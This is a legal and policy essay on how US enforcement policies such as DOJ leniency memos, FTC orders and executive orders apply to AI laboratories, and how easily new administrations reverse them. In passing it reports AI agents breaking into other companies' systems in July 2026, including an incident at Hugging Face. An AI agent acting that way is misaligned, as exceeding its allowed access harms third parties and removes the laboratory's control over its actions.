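Policies differ greatly in how much guidance they give on what the law forbids. In its June 2026 drone memo, DOJ told police officers exactly which acts it would overlook, and its charging policy on hacking gives security researchers similar guidance. But no federal agency appears to have published a view on how careless a laboratory can be with its AI agents before it breaks the law. A laboratory can therefore look up how much confessing to a crime would reduce its penalty, but it cannot find out whether its carelessness was a crime.

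### Why a policy is not a promise

DOJ's charging guidelines disclaim any enforceable right, and executive orders usually end with a similar clause. Courts would often refuse to enforce such policies even without the disclaimer. In the leading case, *United States v. Caceres* (1979), a taxpayer was accused of offering bribes to a tax agent who was secretly transmitting their conversations. The tax service's manual required advance approval from DOJ for such monitoring, and the service had not properly obtained it for two of the meetings. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the recordings anyway, by seven votes to two, because neither the Constitution nor a statute required the approval and Caceres could not claim to have relied on the manual. The Court also worried that throwing out evidence over every broken internal rule would discourage agencies from writing such rules.

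A company that read the leniency policy, confessed, and then faced charges would have a better argument than Caceres had, because it did rely on the policy. But a judge would ask how reasonable it was to rely on a policy that says it creates no rights.

Courts are more sympathetic when the government has told a company that its conduct is legal. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company charged with discharging waste into a river should have been allowed to show that the Army Corps of Engineers' regulations had misled it into thinking the discharge was lawful. The wording of a policy therefore matters. November's legal opinion, which found most drone detection lawful, would help a police officer in court much more than the June memo, which only promised not to prosecute.

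DOJ keeps to its leniency policy mostly because it needs other companies to come forward. If it prosecuted a company that had met every condition, defense lawyers would hear of it within days and advise their clients to stay silent.

### What a company can rely on

Some other instruments do bind the government, each with a drawback for an AI laboratory.

| Instrument | Who can hold the government to it | Drawback for an AI laboratory |
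|---|---|---|
| Policy or priority memo | Usually nobody | The agency can depart from it |
| Binding rule | Everyone the rule covers, until the agency formally changes it | No federal rule covers the containment of AI agents |
| FTC advisory opinion | The company that asked for it | The FTC ordinarily refuses if the conduct is already under investigation |
| Signed agreement with prosecutors | The company that signed it | It usually comes after something has gone wrong |

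An advisory opinion looks like the best fit, because a laboratory could describe a planned test and ask whether it would be legal. Under the FTC's regulations, the commission will not proceed against a company for relying in good faith on its advice, as long as the company disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly if the commission withdraws the advice. But the FTC generally declines to advise on conduct that it or another agency is investigating, or on questions it could answer only after extensive testing. OpenAI and Anthropic are under investigation, and nobody could judge a test environment without examining it closely.

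A company can describe a planned payment to DOJ and get an opinion within 30 days on whether it would violate the foreign bribery law. A favorable opinion creates a presumption that the payment is legal, though prosecutors can rebut it. DOJ offers nothing similar for the hacking law.

Courts treat a signed agreement with prosecutors much like a contract. Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company, signed a leniency agreement with DOJ's Antitrust Division in 2003 after reporting a cartel. DOJ later accused the company of staying in the cartel after discovering it, revoked the agreement and indicted the company. A federal judge dismissed the indictment in 2007, finding that Stolt-Nielsen had kept its side of the agreement. An appeals court had earlier refused to block the indictment, so the company could enforce the agreement only after it was charged.

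### Do more companies come forward?

DOJ received 22 voluntary disclosures of foreign bribery in the pilot program's first year, up from 13 the year before. Over the full 18 months it received 30, up from 18 in the previous 18 months, according to *Trumping Recidivism*. DOJ cited this increase when it made the program permanent.

The raw counts are weaker evidence than they look. Subtracting the one-year figures from the 18-month figures shows that companies made five disclosures in the half-year from October 2014, 13 in the next year, 22 in the year after that, and eight in the last half-year. Disclosures were already rising before the program began, and they slowed toward the end. The numbers are also small enough that, if companies had come forward at random at a constant underlying rate, a gap as wide as 30 against 18 would still occur about one time in nine.

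The DOJ memo that launched the program also announced ten more prosecutors for the foreign bribery unit, an increase of more than half. Companies may have confessed because the terms were better or because they thought they were more likely to get caught, and the counts cannot be used to separate the two explanations.

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, doubted from the start that the terms were good enough. A company that reported itself could get half off the minimum fine, but one that kept quiet and cooperated after being caught could still get a quarter off. In *Assessing the Fraud Section's FCPA Pilot Program*, Arlen argued that serious offenders would therefore stay silent unless they saw at least a one-in-three risk of discovery. The threshold is higher if only the fines are counted. With a minimum fine of $40 million, confessing costs $20 million for certain and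 silence costs $30 million if the government finds out, so silence is cheaper on average until the risk of discovery passes two in three.

The 2026 policy has improved the terms for a company that earns a declination, since it pays no fine. Arlen's objection still applies to a near miss. On the same $40 million, a near miss pays between $10 million and $20 million, while a company that waits until DOJ calls might pay $20 million. Even with the largest discount, confessing costs less on average than waiting only if discovery is more likely than not, as it often will be after an agent incident.

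Later figures show that few companies use these policies. Gibson Dunn counted 74 public corporate resolutions in 2025, down from 104 in 2024, and only six cited voluntary disclosure. Those six companies almost certainly came forward under the previous administration, so their cases don't show how companies responded to the terms DOJ announced in 2025. Gibson Dunn lists four declinations under DOJ's disclosure policies for 2025, while Paul Weiss reports five.

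The March 2026 policy is too new to judge. DOJ announced the first declination under it little more than a week after releasing it, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The company must therefore have decided to confess before the policy existed.

All these counts omit companies that found a crime and said nothing, and nobody knows how many did. Six disclosures would be an excellent result if ten companies had something to disclose and a poor one if 1,000 did.

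In 2023 the Criminal Division began rewarding companies that withheld pay from employees involved in misconduct. By November 2024, 16 companies had agreed to tie pay to compliance, and DOJ called the program a success, but it required that agreement from every company that settled with the division. Three companies went on to withhold pay, which is a better measure of success because withholding was optional and earned them a discount.

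None of this research concerns AI developers, and it applies to them only in part. They have more reason than a bribe-payer to expect their conduct to be discovered, but less reason to think they have a crime to confess.

The companies' actions in the summer of 2026 are a better guide to how they behave, though a limited one. Anthropic, Meta and Google all followed OpenAI in disclosing incidents before any government had sued over one. Fear of enforcement may have played a part, but so may concern about the press, customers, or a victim speaking first.

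### What companies told investors after the AI-washing cases

The SEC's AI-washing cases offer another test, because public companies must describe their business and its risks in annual reports that anyone can search. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports for *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. The researchers also read a sample of 50 companies' reports closely and found that many of the warnings were generic or gave no detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

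The share of companies mentioning AI anywhere in their reports rose from 19 percent for 2022 to 35 percent for 2023. The SEC had been warning companies about AI washing during this period, so enforcement could be part of the explanation, but the timing suggests it is a small part. The SEC announced its first two AI-washing cases on 18 March 2024, after the mid-March deadline for larger companies with December year-ends to file their 2023 reports. Smaller companies had until about 1 April, which gave them little time to react. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a simpler explanation for the rise.

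*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examined whether companies were describing AI they already used. A language model classified about 26,000 passages on AI from the filings of S&P 500 companies, and a human check of 1,000 passages was used to correct for its errors. From 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, passages about AI became 6.3 times as frequent, but those reporting actual use became only 3.3 times as frequent, so their share fell from about 26 percent to 13 percent.

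The study was not designed to test whether that fall was a response to the SEC. It divides the data at the end of 2022, more than a year before the first cases. It is also unclear whether enforcement should raise or lower the share. A company worried about enforcement might delete a doubtful claim that it already uses AI, which would lower the share, or replace vague enthusiasm with a specific claim that it can prove, which would raise it. Competition further complicates the interpretation. *Caught up in the AI rat race* examines whether pressure from rivals leads companies to exaggerate their AI investments or to keep quiet about them to protect trade secrets.

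Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that several studies found companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance on the subject, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures improved. AI guidance may have a similar effect, since a company can add a paragraph to its risk section much more easily than it can change how it tests its models.

Ordinary public companies may also have thought that little in the AI-washing cases applied to them. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* notes that the SEC had mostly pursued alleged fraud schemes and exaggerated claims of AI capability, and had left mainstream filings alone. Among frontier developers, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft filed annual reports throughout these years, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private and filed none, so these studies can't show whether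 the SEC made either of those two more careful.

### Useful notice or more guesswork?

DOJ's best argument for publishing its expectations is that companies, unlike crime families, have compliance officers who can use them. The head of the Criminal Division, a former mafia prosecutor, made this point in the 2024 post on transparency. If the government says openly what it will look for, the people inside a company who want it to obey the law can show those expectations to the board when they ask for money. The argument applies well to AI laboratories. A safety team that wants someone on duty whenever agents run over a weekend can point out that a prosecutor would ask who was monitoring them.

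Policies are also quick and easy to change. DOJ added questions about AI to its compliance guide in September 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, without formal rulemaking. It can fix mistakes just as quickly. The chemical company Albemarle disclosed bribery before DOJ knew about it, but too slowly to count as "reasonably prompt", so it lost its chance of a declination. DOJ gave it a non-prosecution agreement and 45 percent off its fine, and later amended the policy to help other companies that narrowly miss the deadline.

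The same case shows how much can depend on an undefined phrase. The law firm Faegre Drinker thinks the 2026 policy may make disclosure decisions "somewhat more predictable", but warns that companies may have to decide before they know all the facts (*The Department of Justice Introduces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026). According to Sidley's *Don't Wait*, the new head of the Criminal Division urged companies in May to do that. For an AI laboratory, the missing facts may include whether any employee knew what the agent was doing, which probably determines whether there was a crime.

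Vague standards can also push companies in opposite directions. Suppose prosecutors have said they expect a laboratory to spend $1 million isolating its tests. If it falls short, Laboratory A expects to lose $5 million on average and Laboratory B expects to lose $1.2 million, so both spend the $1 million.

Now suppose prosecutors ask only for "adequate" isolation, and the laboratories think the line could be anywhere between $500,000 and $1.5 million. Laboratory A spends the full $1.5 million to be safe. Laboratory B would also have to spend $1.5 million to be sure of complying, but that is more than the $1.2 million it expects to lose by doing nothing, so it does nothing. The vague standard has made the cautious laboratory overspend and the other one give up. (Somebody worried about AI accidents might not mind the overspending, since a laboratory's own budget ignores most of the harm it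 could do to other people.)

The policy's predictability also depends on who applies it. DOJ says it wants "uniformity, predictability and fairness", according to Governance Intelligence's *DOJ unveils nationwide policy to boost corporate self-reporting* (2026). But each of the 93 U.S. Attorneys' Offices still judges whether a disclosure was voluntary and whether a company cooperated. Michael Harper, a defense lawyer, told The Washington Times (2026) that the policy was a step in the right direction, but that it remained to be seen whether some offices would try to become known as friendlier places to confess. If they do, companies will learn more from each office's record than from the policy, and no office has such a record for AI incidents yet.

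Compliance staff have to deal with much of the remaining uncertainty. Nicodemus, who edits the trade publication Compliance Week, wrote that DOJ's AI questions appeared to make compliance teams responsible for the safe use of AI at their companies. Nicodemus added that many people in the field thought DOJ was setting expectations because Congress seemed unwilling to pass a law. A compliance officer trained to spot bribes and false invoices will struggle to judge whether a test environment can contain a model that is good at hacking. The engineers who can judge this may never have read the guide, and they often work for the managers who want the test finished.

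## How easily can a new administration reverse these policies?

A new administration can undo most of these enforcement policies within days, because the last one made them with a signature or a vote. The administration that took office in 2025 dropped some of the Biden administration's AI policies at once but kept others, and DOJ extended one of those in December 2026. A new administration can also reverse a decision not to prosecute. If DOJ never charges anyone over the agent break-ins of July 2026, a later Attorney General can usually reopen the matter until July 2031.

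### What it takes to undo each instrument

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Whoever next holds the office | Nothing, or give a different speech |
| Memo to prosecutors | The Attorney General or the Deputy | Sign a new memo |
| Executive order | The President | Sign a new order |
| Policy statement | A majority of the agency's commissioners | Vote |
| FTC consent order | A majority of the commissioners | Reopen the case, hear the company if it objects, and vote |
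| Rule | The agency | Publish a proposal, take comments, and give reasons that survive in court |
| Statute | Congress and the President | Pass a new law |

An administration can reverse a policy set out in a speech, memo, executive order or policy statement without consulting anyone outside the government. President Biden signed an order on AI in October 2023 that required testing and reporting by some developers, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. The law firm Linklaters (2026) warns clients that the June 2026 order, including its ban on mandatory licensing, is just as easy to revise or repeal.

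A consent order is easier to loosen than to tighten because a company facing stricter terms could demand a hearing and then appeal. The FTC canceled its order against Rytr a year after approving it, and Rytr welcomed the cancellation.

Rules last longer because the agency has to justify changing them. In 1981 the new Reagan administration canceled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons. (Congress can cancel a recent rule more quickly, by a simple majority in each house and the President's signature.) None of the federal AI policies discussed so far is a rule, so none has this protection.

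The table shows how hard each instrument is to undo, but that is a poor predictor of how long it will last. The FTC could have withdrawn its 1983 statement on deception at any meeting since, but has kept it through six changes of party in the White House.

### What became of the harsher sentences

On 7 March 2024, Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General and DOJ's second-ranking official, told white-collar lawyers in San Francisco that prosecutors would seek "stiffer sentences" when people or companies deliberately used AI to make white-collar crime much more harmful (SecurityWeek, *Justice Department Beefs up Focus on Artificial Intelligence Enforcement*, 2024). DOJ also instructed federal prosecutors to do this, according to *Shaping the Department's Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, its own list of its AI work between 2021 and 2025.

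Prosecutors can only recommend a sentence to the judge. So DOJ tried to write its promise of longer sentences for crimes involving AI into the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow. White & Case's *DOJ Recommends AI-Specific Sentencing Enhancement* explains that DOJ's Criminal Division proposed an increase for any defendant who used AI to prepare a crime, commit it or avoid getting caught. The guidelines already have an increase for "sophisticated means", but it covers only certain offenses, and prosecutors have to show that the methods were sophisticated.

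That existing increase is two levels on the guidelines' scale. For a first offender, going from level 24 to level 26 raises the recommended prison range from 51 to 63 months to 63 to 78 months, so an AI increase of the same size would have added 12 to 15 months.

DOJ could not adopt the change itself because the U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency in the judicial branch, sets the guidelines. The Commission has not adopted an AI increase. It came closest with a draft for 2026 under which using "advanced or emerging technologies" in an unusual way could have counted as sophisticated means. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, read the wording as aimed at AI and objected. On 16 April the Commission adopted seven amendments, on subjects such as drug offenses, inflation adjustments and sentencing for multiple counts. The list in Resch (2026), *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, includes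 nothing on AI. According to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*, the Commission also did not adopt a proposal to abolish the sophisticated-means increase.

If the U.S. Sentencing Commission had agreed with DOJ in 2024, the increase would have been much harder for the new administration to undo, because the Commission would have had to vote again and send an amendment to Congress. Amendments take effect unless Congress acts to stop them (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Federal Register Notice*, 2026).

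DOJ does not appear to have announced whether it withdrew the instruction to prosecutors to seek longer sentences for AI-assisted crimes. A defense lawyer whose client used a chatbot to write scam emails cannot tell from public documents whether the prosecutor is supposed to ask for extra time. The current administration is pursuing a similar aim in a different way. Its June 2026 order calls for more cases over AI-assisted hacking and does not mention longer sentences.

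### Dropped, kept and rewritten

Monaco's other initiative lasted longer. In March 2024 she told the Criminal Division to consider AI risks when judging companies' compliance programs. Shearman's *A Stark Warning from the DOJ to Consider AI risks* (2024) described this as part of the government's response to Biden's executive order. The resulting questions about AI risks were still in use almost two years after the order ended, and on 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche added to them.

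Blanche's memo tells prosecutors to check whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told an AI system to do and what it did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors should also ask whether it was reasonable for a company to choose "zero data retention", under which the AI provider keeps no copy of prompts and answers. The memo calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout because the President ordered agencies in September to use that term.

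The memo is also DOJ's most direct statement yet on runaway agents. In it, DOJ says that a system's unexpected behavior does not create criminal liability on its own, and that weak controls do not necessarily prove the state of mind that most crimes require. This fits the view of the lawyers who doubt that DOJ could bring a hacking charge over the summer's incidents. DOJ also says it will not be a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

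The next Attorney General could quickly withdraw Blanche's guidance, which imposes no new legal duties. The Department of Justice (2026) said the guidance would provide "predictability", but DOJ's AI task force may revise it as the technology changes.

DOJ's position on price fixing has barely changed. The Biden-era list stated that "price fixing using AI is still price fixing", and the Antitrust Division gave much the same warning about shared pricing models in June 2026. The FTC has also kept bringing AI-washing cases.

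DOJ has reversed its position on algorithmic discrimination. The same list of the department's achievements included cases against companies whose algorithms treated people unequally. In April 2025 the President told agencies to give low priority to cases that rest only on unequal results between groups. A year later, DOJ argued in court that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination was itself discriminatory.

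The policies that survived require little of an AI company until somebody has broken a law, while those that were reversed required companies to test and report, or limited what a product could do. The sample is small, but it suggests that a new administration would be more likely to reverse a strict policy on how laboratories contain their agents than a policy against lying about those agents.

The President can also change course without an election. In September 2026, Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" and, on the 29th, signed the safety accord with the AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At the start of the year, DOJ set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In November it created another to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to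 police AI misuse*).

### Crypto and foreign bribery

DOJ's reversal on crypto shows how quickly it can pull back enforcement. On 7 April 2025 Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, signed a memo titled "Ending Regulation by Prosecution". It instructed prosecutors not to charge crypto businesses with breaking licensing and registration rules unless the defendant knew of the rule and willfully broke it. *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets* (Cohen, Wible and colleagues, 2025) reports that DOJ also disbanded its crypto enforcement team and planned to close investigations that did not fit the new policy. The next day the acting head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which polices derivatives markets, told staff to follow many of the same principles. The SEC had already begun dropping crypto cases that did not involve fraud.

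The law firm Pillsbury (2025) thought the practical effect on prosecutions might be limited, because fraud, hacking and money laundering remained priorities. The trial of Roman Storm that July gives this view some support. Prosecutors in Manhattan tried him over software that hides the source of crypto payments. They had dropped the part of one charge that concerned registration, and the jury convicted him on the rest of that charge.

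DOJ reversed its policy on foreign bribery twice in four months. On 10 February 2025 the President ordered a pause in new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids companies to bribe foreign officials. Congress had not amended the law. On 9 June Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche restarted enforcement under new guidelines that favor cases where bribery helps cartels, harms national security or makes American companies lose business. Opening a case now requires a senior official's approval.

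A company's lawyers could not have planned for this change in priorities. One major carmaker had told federal investigators about possible bribery by a foreign subsidiary, and in June 2025 DOJ closed the case, citing its priorities. The carmaker had presumably paid for an investigation and faced possible charges, while a rival that bribed officials and kept quiet would have avoided both.

### What the 23,000 closed cases are

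The carmaker's case was one of more than 23,000 that DOJ closed without charges in the administration's first six months. That figure comes from an analysis of two decades of department data by ProPublica (2026), a nonprofit newsroom. In February 2025 alone, DOJ closed nearly 11,000 cases; the previous monthly record was just over 6,500.

The count covers criminal matters that investigators referred to DOJ, mostly under earlier administrations, and prosecutors then declined. These include nearly 5,000 drug cases, more than 1,300 terrorism and national security cases, over 900 cases of federal program or procurement fraud, and 25 foreign bribery cases. The count leaves out civil cases and the work of the FTC, the SEC and the states. Because it includes the ordinary declinations that any administration makes, it overstates the effect of the change in government.

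It is hard to say how far the number of closed cases overstates the effect of the new priorities. DOJ told ProPublica that it was cleaning up its records and had reviewed all pending matters opened before the 2023 fiscal year. If a prosecutor gave up on a case in 2021 and nobody closed the file until 2025, the new priorities did not cause the case to be dropped. But ProPublica also found that the department had allowed ten days for a review that would normally take months, and former prosecutors could not recall a similar order. DOJ recorded "prioritization of federal resources and interests" as the reason for closing some cases, including over 100 on health care fraud, which it had named as a priority.

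### A closed file can be reopened

A prosecutor's decision not to charge is not an acquittal, so the constitutional ban on trying someone twice does not apply. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Enforcement Vacuum Opens a Strategy Window for Defendants* (2026), a column by a sentencing consultant, warns that each administration is "followed by one that inherits every file it closes". (The consultant sells help to people in this position. The column also calls the 23,000 "defendants", although ProPublica counted cases.)

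The statute of limitations for most federal crimes, including hacking, is five years from the offense. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, so prosecutors could bring a hacking charge until about 11 July 2031. The next President takes office on 20 January 2029 and will have almost two and a half years to review the case. Similarly, a company that paid a bribe in March 2025, during the pause, can face charges until March 2030.

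Prosecutors sometimes have more time. A lie to the FBI in 2028 would be a new crime with its own five-year deadline. The limit for fraud that affects a bank is ten years. Congress can extend a deadline that has not yet passed, as it did in 2022 when it raised the limit for fraud in the pandemic loan program from five years to ten. The Supreme Court held in *Stogner v. California* (2003) that Congress cannot revive a case after the deadline has passed.

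A new administration could not change what the law required in July 2026. Like the current one, it would have to prove that somebody at OpenAI intended the access. It might have better evidence by then, because California's lawsuit could uncover internal messages.

Other forms of leniency are permanent. In February 2025 the SEC dropped its suit against the crypto exchange Coinbase on terms that bar it from suing again over the same claims. The next month the President pardoned another exchange, BitMEX, which a court had fined $100 million ten weeks earlier. A later President cannot revoke a pardon. A President who wanted to protect an AI company beyond 2029 could therefore do so only by openly pardoning it.

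A signed agreement also outlasts the officials who made it, although it often binds only the office that signed. Boeing reached a deferred prosecution agreement over two fatal crashes of its 737 Max on 7 January 2021, 13 days before President Biden took office. The new administration left it in place. In May 2024 DOJ told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal. After the next change of administration, DOJ offered a non-prosecution agreement, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

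### What this does to a company today

Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the current administration will charge it over an incident. It also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the next administration will be stricter, and a 10 percent chance that a stricter DOJ would charge it. The next administration adds 5 percentage points, for a total risk of about 6 percent. If the penalty is $100 million, the expected cost is about $6 million, $5 million of which comes from the next administration.

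A company racing its rivals may care much less about a fine in four years than about one now. If it discounts the future by 30 percent a year, a $100 million fine four years away matters as much to it as a $35 million fine today, and the total expected cost drops to about $2.75 million. The managers who made the decision may also have left by then. Long deadlines therefore deter an AI company less than their length suggests, though still more than current officials would alone.

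The prospect of a new administration can also weaken enforcement under a strict one. A company under investigation in 2024 had a reason to delay its responses until after the election, and some companies that did so probably had their cases closed in 2025.

A company with something to settle has an incentive to sign an agreement under a lenient administration, while the terms are good. A declination under the March 2026 leniency policy is less secure than an agreement because a later DOJ could reconsider it, though doing so would discourage other companies from confessing.

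Change may come before 2029. Democrats made large gains in the November 2026 elections, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects more congressional oversight. Congressional committees cannot prosecute anyone, but they can publish documents that prosecutors may later read. The firm advises AI companies to review their past dealings with the government, check how they retain documents, assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general, and think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

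### Who controls the FTC and the SEC

For most of the past century, the FTC changed direction more slowly than DOJ. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and a President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Biden, for example, took office in January 2021, but Democrats did not gain a majority at the FTC until June. They lost it in October and regained it in May 2022.

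In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on removing commissioners violates the separation of powers. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them, and that the President must be able to control anyone who exercises this executive power. The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

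The ruling itself covers only the FTC, and Roberts avoided applying it to other officials, according to HR Dive. The CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, reads it as covering the SEC as well and expects worse "regulatory whiplash". It is probably right about the SEC, which also writes rules and sues companies, and whose founding law never said that commissioners could be removed only for cause. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court preserved the independence of the Federal Reserve's leadership, according to Paul Weiss (2026).

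The President was already directing both agencies before the ruling. In February 2025 he ordered them to submit significant rules for White House review and to follow his and the Attorney General's reading of the law. In October 2026 he put the FTC's chair in joint charge of the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). An AI company can now treat the FTC's priorities as the President's, at least until the next President takes over.

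Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo told NPR that agency policy already swung between administrations and that the swings are likely to grow (NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure*). The dissenting justices were also concerned that regulated companies had relied on the agencies' independence. Roberts answered that the public's interest in knowing whom to blame and vote out matters more.

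A new President might still not gain control of the FTC immediately in 2029. They could fire every commissioner on the first day, but the Senate must approve replacements, and the chair must be a sitting commissioner. If all the commissioners were Republicans, a Democratic President would have to leave one of them in charge for weeks or months. Knowing the President could fire them at any time, that chair might well start dropping the old policies before a successor arrived.

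Companies have also lost a way to anticipate policy changes. When both parties had seats on the FTC, the minority's dissents showed what the agency might do after the next election. Ferguson's 2024 dissent in the Rytr case contained much of the reasoning that the FTC used to cancel the order a year later. The commission now has no Democrats, so companies have no Democratic dissents to help them predict how a Democratic FTC would view their agent tests.

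*Slaughter* did not change the procedures for making and repealing rules. A President who wanted a policy on AI agents to outlast the administration could have the FTC issue it as a rule, and a successor would need evidence and reasons to repeal it. Writing the rule would take years under the procedure for Section 5 rules, and the FTC does not appear to have started.

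## Is governing by enforcement choice legitimate?

Enforcement policies are easy to reverse because they don't need Congress's approval. Some critics object to governing this way for the same reason. Congress is supposed to decide what companies may do, and officials who announce which violations they will ignore come close to deciding it themselves. Most enforcement choices are still lawful. The serious doubts concern blanket promises not to enforce a law and cases in which officials target a company because of what it said or whom it supported.

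Two invented policies help to show where the arguments lead:

- The reporting promise: the Attorney General announces that for two years DOJ will not bring hacking charges against any AI laboratory that reports an agent incident within 72 hours.
- The example: four laboratories have had agent incidents, and DOJ decides to bring the toughest case it can against one of them to frighten the other three.

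### Why a refusal to enforce is so hard to challenge

The Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Both sides of the argument rely on this clause because it gives the President responsibility for enforcement and also requires loyalty to the laws Congress wrote. Goldsmith and Manning pointed out in *The Protean Take Care Clause* (2016) that the Supreme Court has drawn several quite different principles from the clause, often with little explanation.

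The leading case on refusals to enforce is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Several prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to intervene, arguing that it had approved the drugs for medical use, not executions. The FDA refused, and the prisoners sued.

The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. An agency has to judge whether a case is worth its resources, whether it would succeed, and how it fits with the agency's other work, and the agency knows more about these things than a court does. Declining to enforce also doesn't coerce anyone, and when an agency does enforce, the target can challenge the action in court. The Court compared the refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which the Take Care Clause leaves to the executive branch.

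Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. The Court's example was a law on union elections, under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a member's complaint and "shall" sue if the Secretary finds probable cause. The Court also left open whether judges could intervene if an agency "consciously and expressly" adopted a policy so extreme that it abdicated its duties, or if a refusal violated someone's constitutional rights.

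Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but thought the presumption conflicted with the rule of law. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce like any other agency decision, while deferring to an agency that was honestly rationing its resources.

Two of the prisoners' failed arguments would probably fail in an AI case too. They argued that the drug law required enforcement because it says violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined. The Court noted that this wording is common in criminal statutes and does not oblige anyone to prosecute every violator. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has similar wording. The prisoners also cited a policy statement in which the FDA had called itself "obligated" to investigate certain drug uses, but the Court gave it no weight. Citing the President's June 2026 order on AI-assisted hacking would likewise not help someone trying to force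 DOJ to charge a laboratory.

In 2023 the Court made such challenges even harder. The Biden administration had told immigration officers to concentrate on people who threatened national security, public safety or border security. Texas and Louisiana sued, arguing that federal law required more arrests and that they were paying more for prisons and public services because too few were made. They lost 8–1 in *United States v. Texas* because the majority held that they lacked standing, meaning an injury of the kind that lets someone sue. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts have no history of ordering the executive branch to make more arrests or bring more prosecutions (Howe 2023, *Texas and Louisiana lack right to challenge Biden immigration policy, court rules*). The statutes in that case also contained the word "shall", so that word alone may no longer be enough to get a case into court.

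Kavanaugh left room for some later cases, such as those in which Congress has expressly given someone the right to sue or the executive has wholly abandoned its duty to enforce. But the decision will probably also affect states' challenges to federal enforcement policy outside immigration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits States’ Ability to Challenge Immigration Enforcement Policies*.

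Almost nobody could therefore challenge the reporting promise in court.

| Who might object | Why a suit against DOJ would probably fail | What they could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The company the agent hacked | A victim has no legal right to somebody else's prosecution | Sue the laboratory |
| A rival laboratory | It has no legal right to the prosecution either | Give evidence to a state attorney general |
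| A state | *United States v. Texas* | Enforce its own laws |
| A member of Congress | Individual legislators can rarely sue over how the executive applies a law | Hold hearings, cut funding, propose a statute |

The promise would not count as abdication, because DOJ would still enforce the hacking law against everyone else. But a policy that nobody can sue over can still be unconstitutional, and the President and Congress have to settle that question between them.

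### When does a promise become a repeal?

Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia, starts from the fact that no government can enforce every law against everyone. In *The President's Enforcement Power* (2013), she treats enforcement as a legitimate way for presidents to make national policy, and one of the main ways they do so. But she criticizes presidents for doing it haphazardly and often out of sight. She wants the White House to coordinate enforcement openly, so that voters and Congress can see who made each choice and why.

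Andrias's argument favors the reporting promise, because DOJ would publish it, the Attorney General would sign it, and anyone could criticize it. Without a published promise, prosecutors might decline to prosecute the same laboratories, and voters would never find out. The argument is weaker in that few people will choose a President over DOJ's treatment of agent incidents, so in practice the accountability would have to come from Congress and the press.

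Law professor Zachary Price takes a stricter view in *Enforcement Discretion and Executive Duty* (2014). He accepts that prosecutors can decline individual cases, for lack of resources or because a charge would be unjust. But he argues that, unless Congress agrees, a President may not license illegal conduct in advance or stop enforcing a law against a whole category of offenders because the administration dislikes the law. He bases this partly on the English Bill of Rights of 1689, in which Parliament condemned the power kings had claimed to suspend laws and excuse favored people from them. He reads the Take Care Clause as a rejection of the same power.

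The TikTok ban illustrates the worry that a president can suspend a law by declining to enforce it. In 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from serving the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before it took effect in January 2025. The President then told DOJ not to enforce it for 75 days and extended the pause several times. The Attorney General wrote to companies including Apple and Google that they had not broken the law and that DOJ was giving up any claims against them. The ban had almost no effect for a year, although Congress had not changed the law.

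DOJ's June 2026 drone memo also licensed conduct in advance, but it is much easier to defend than the TikTok policy, which blocked what Congress wanted. Congress had already approved drone detection by trained officers, so the memo carried out Congress's wishes.

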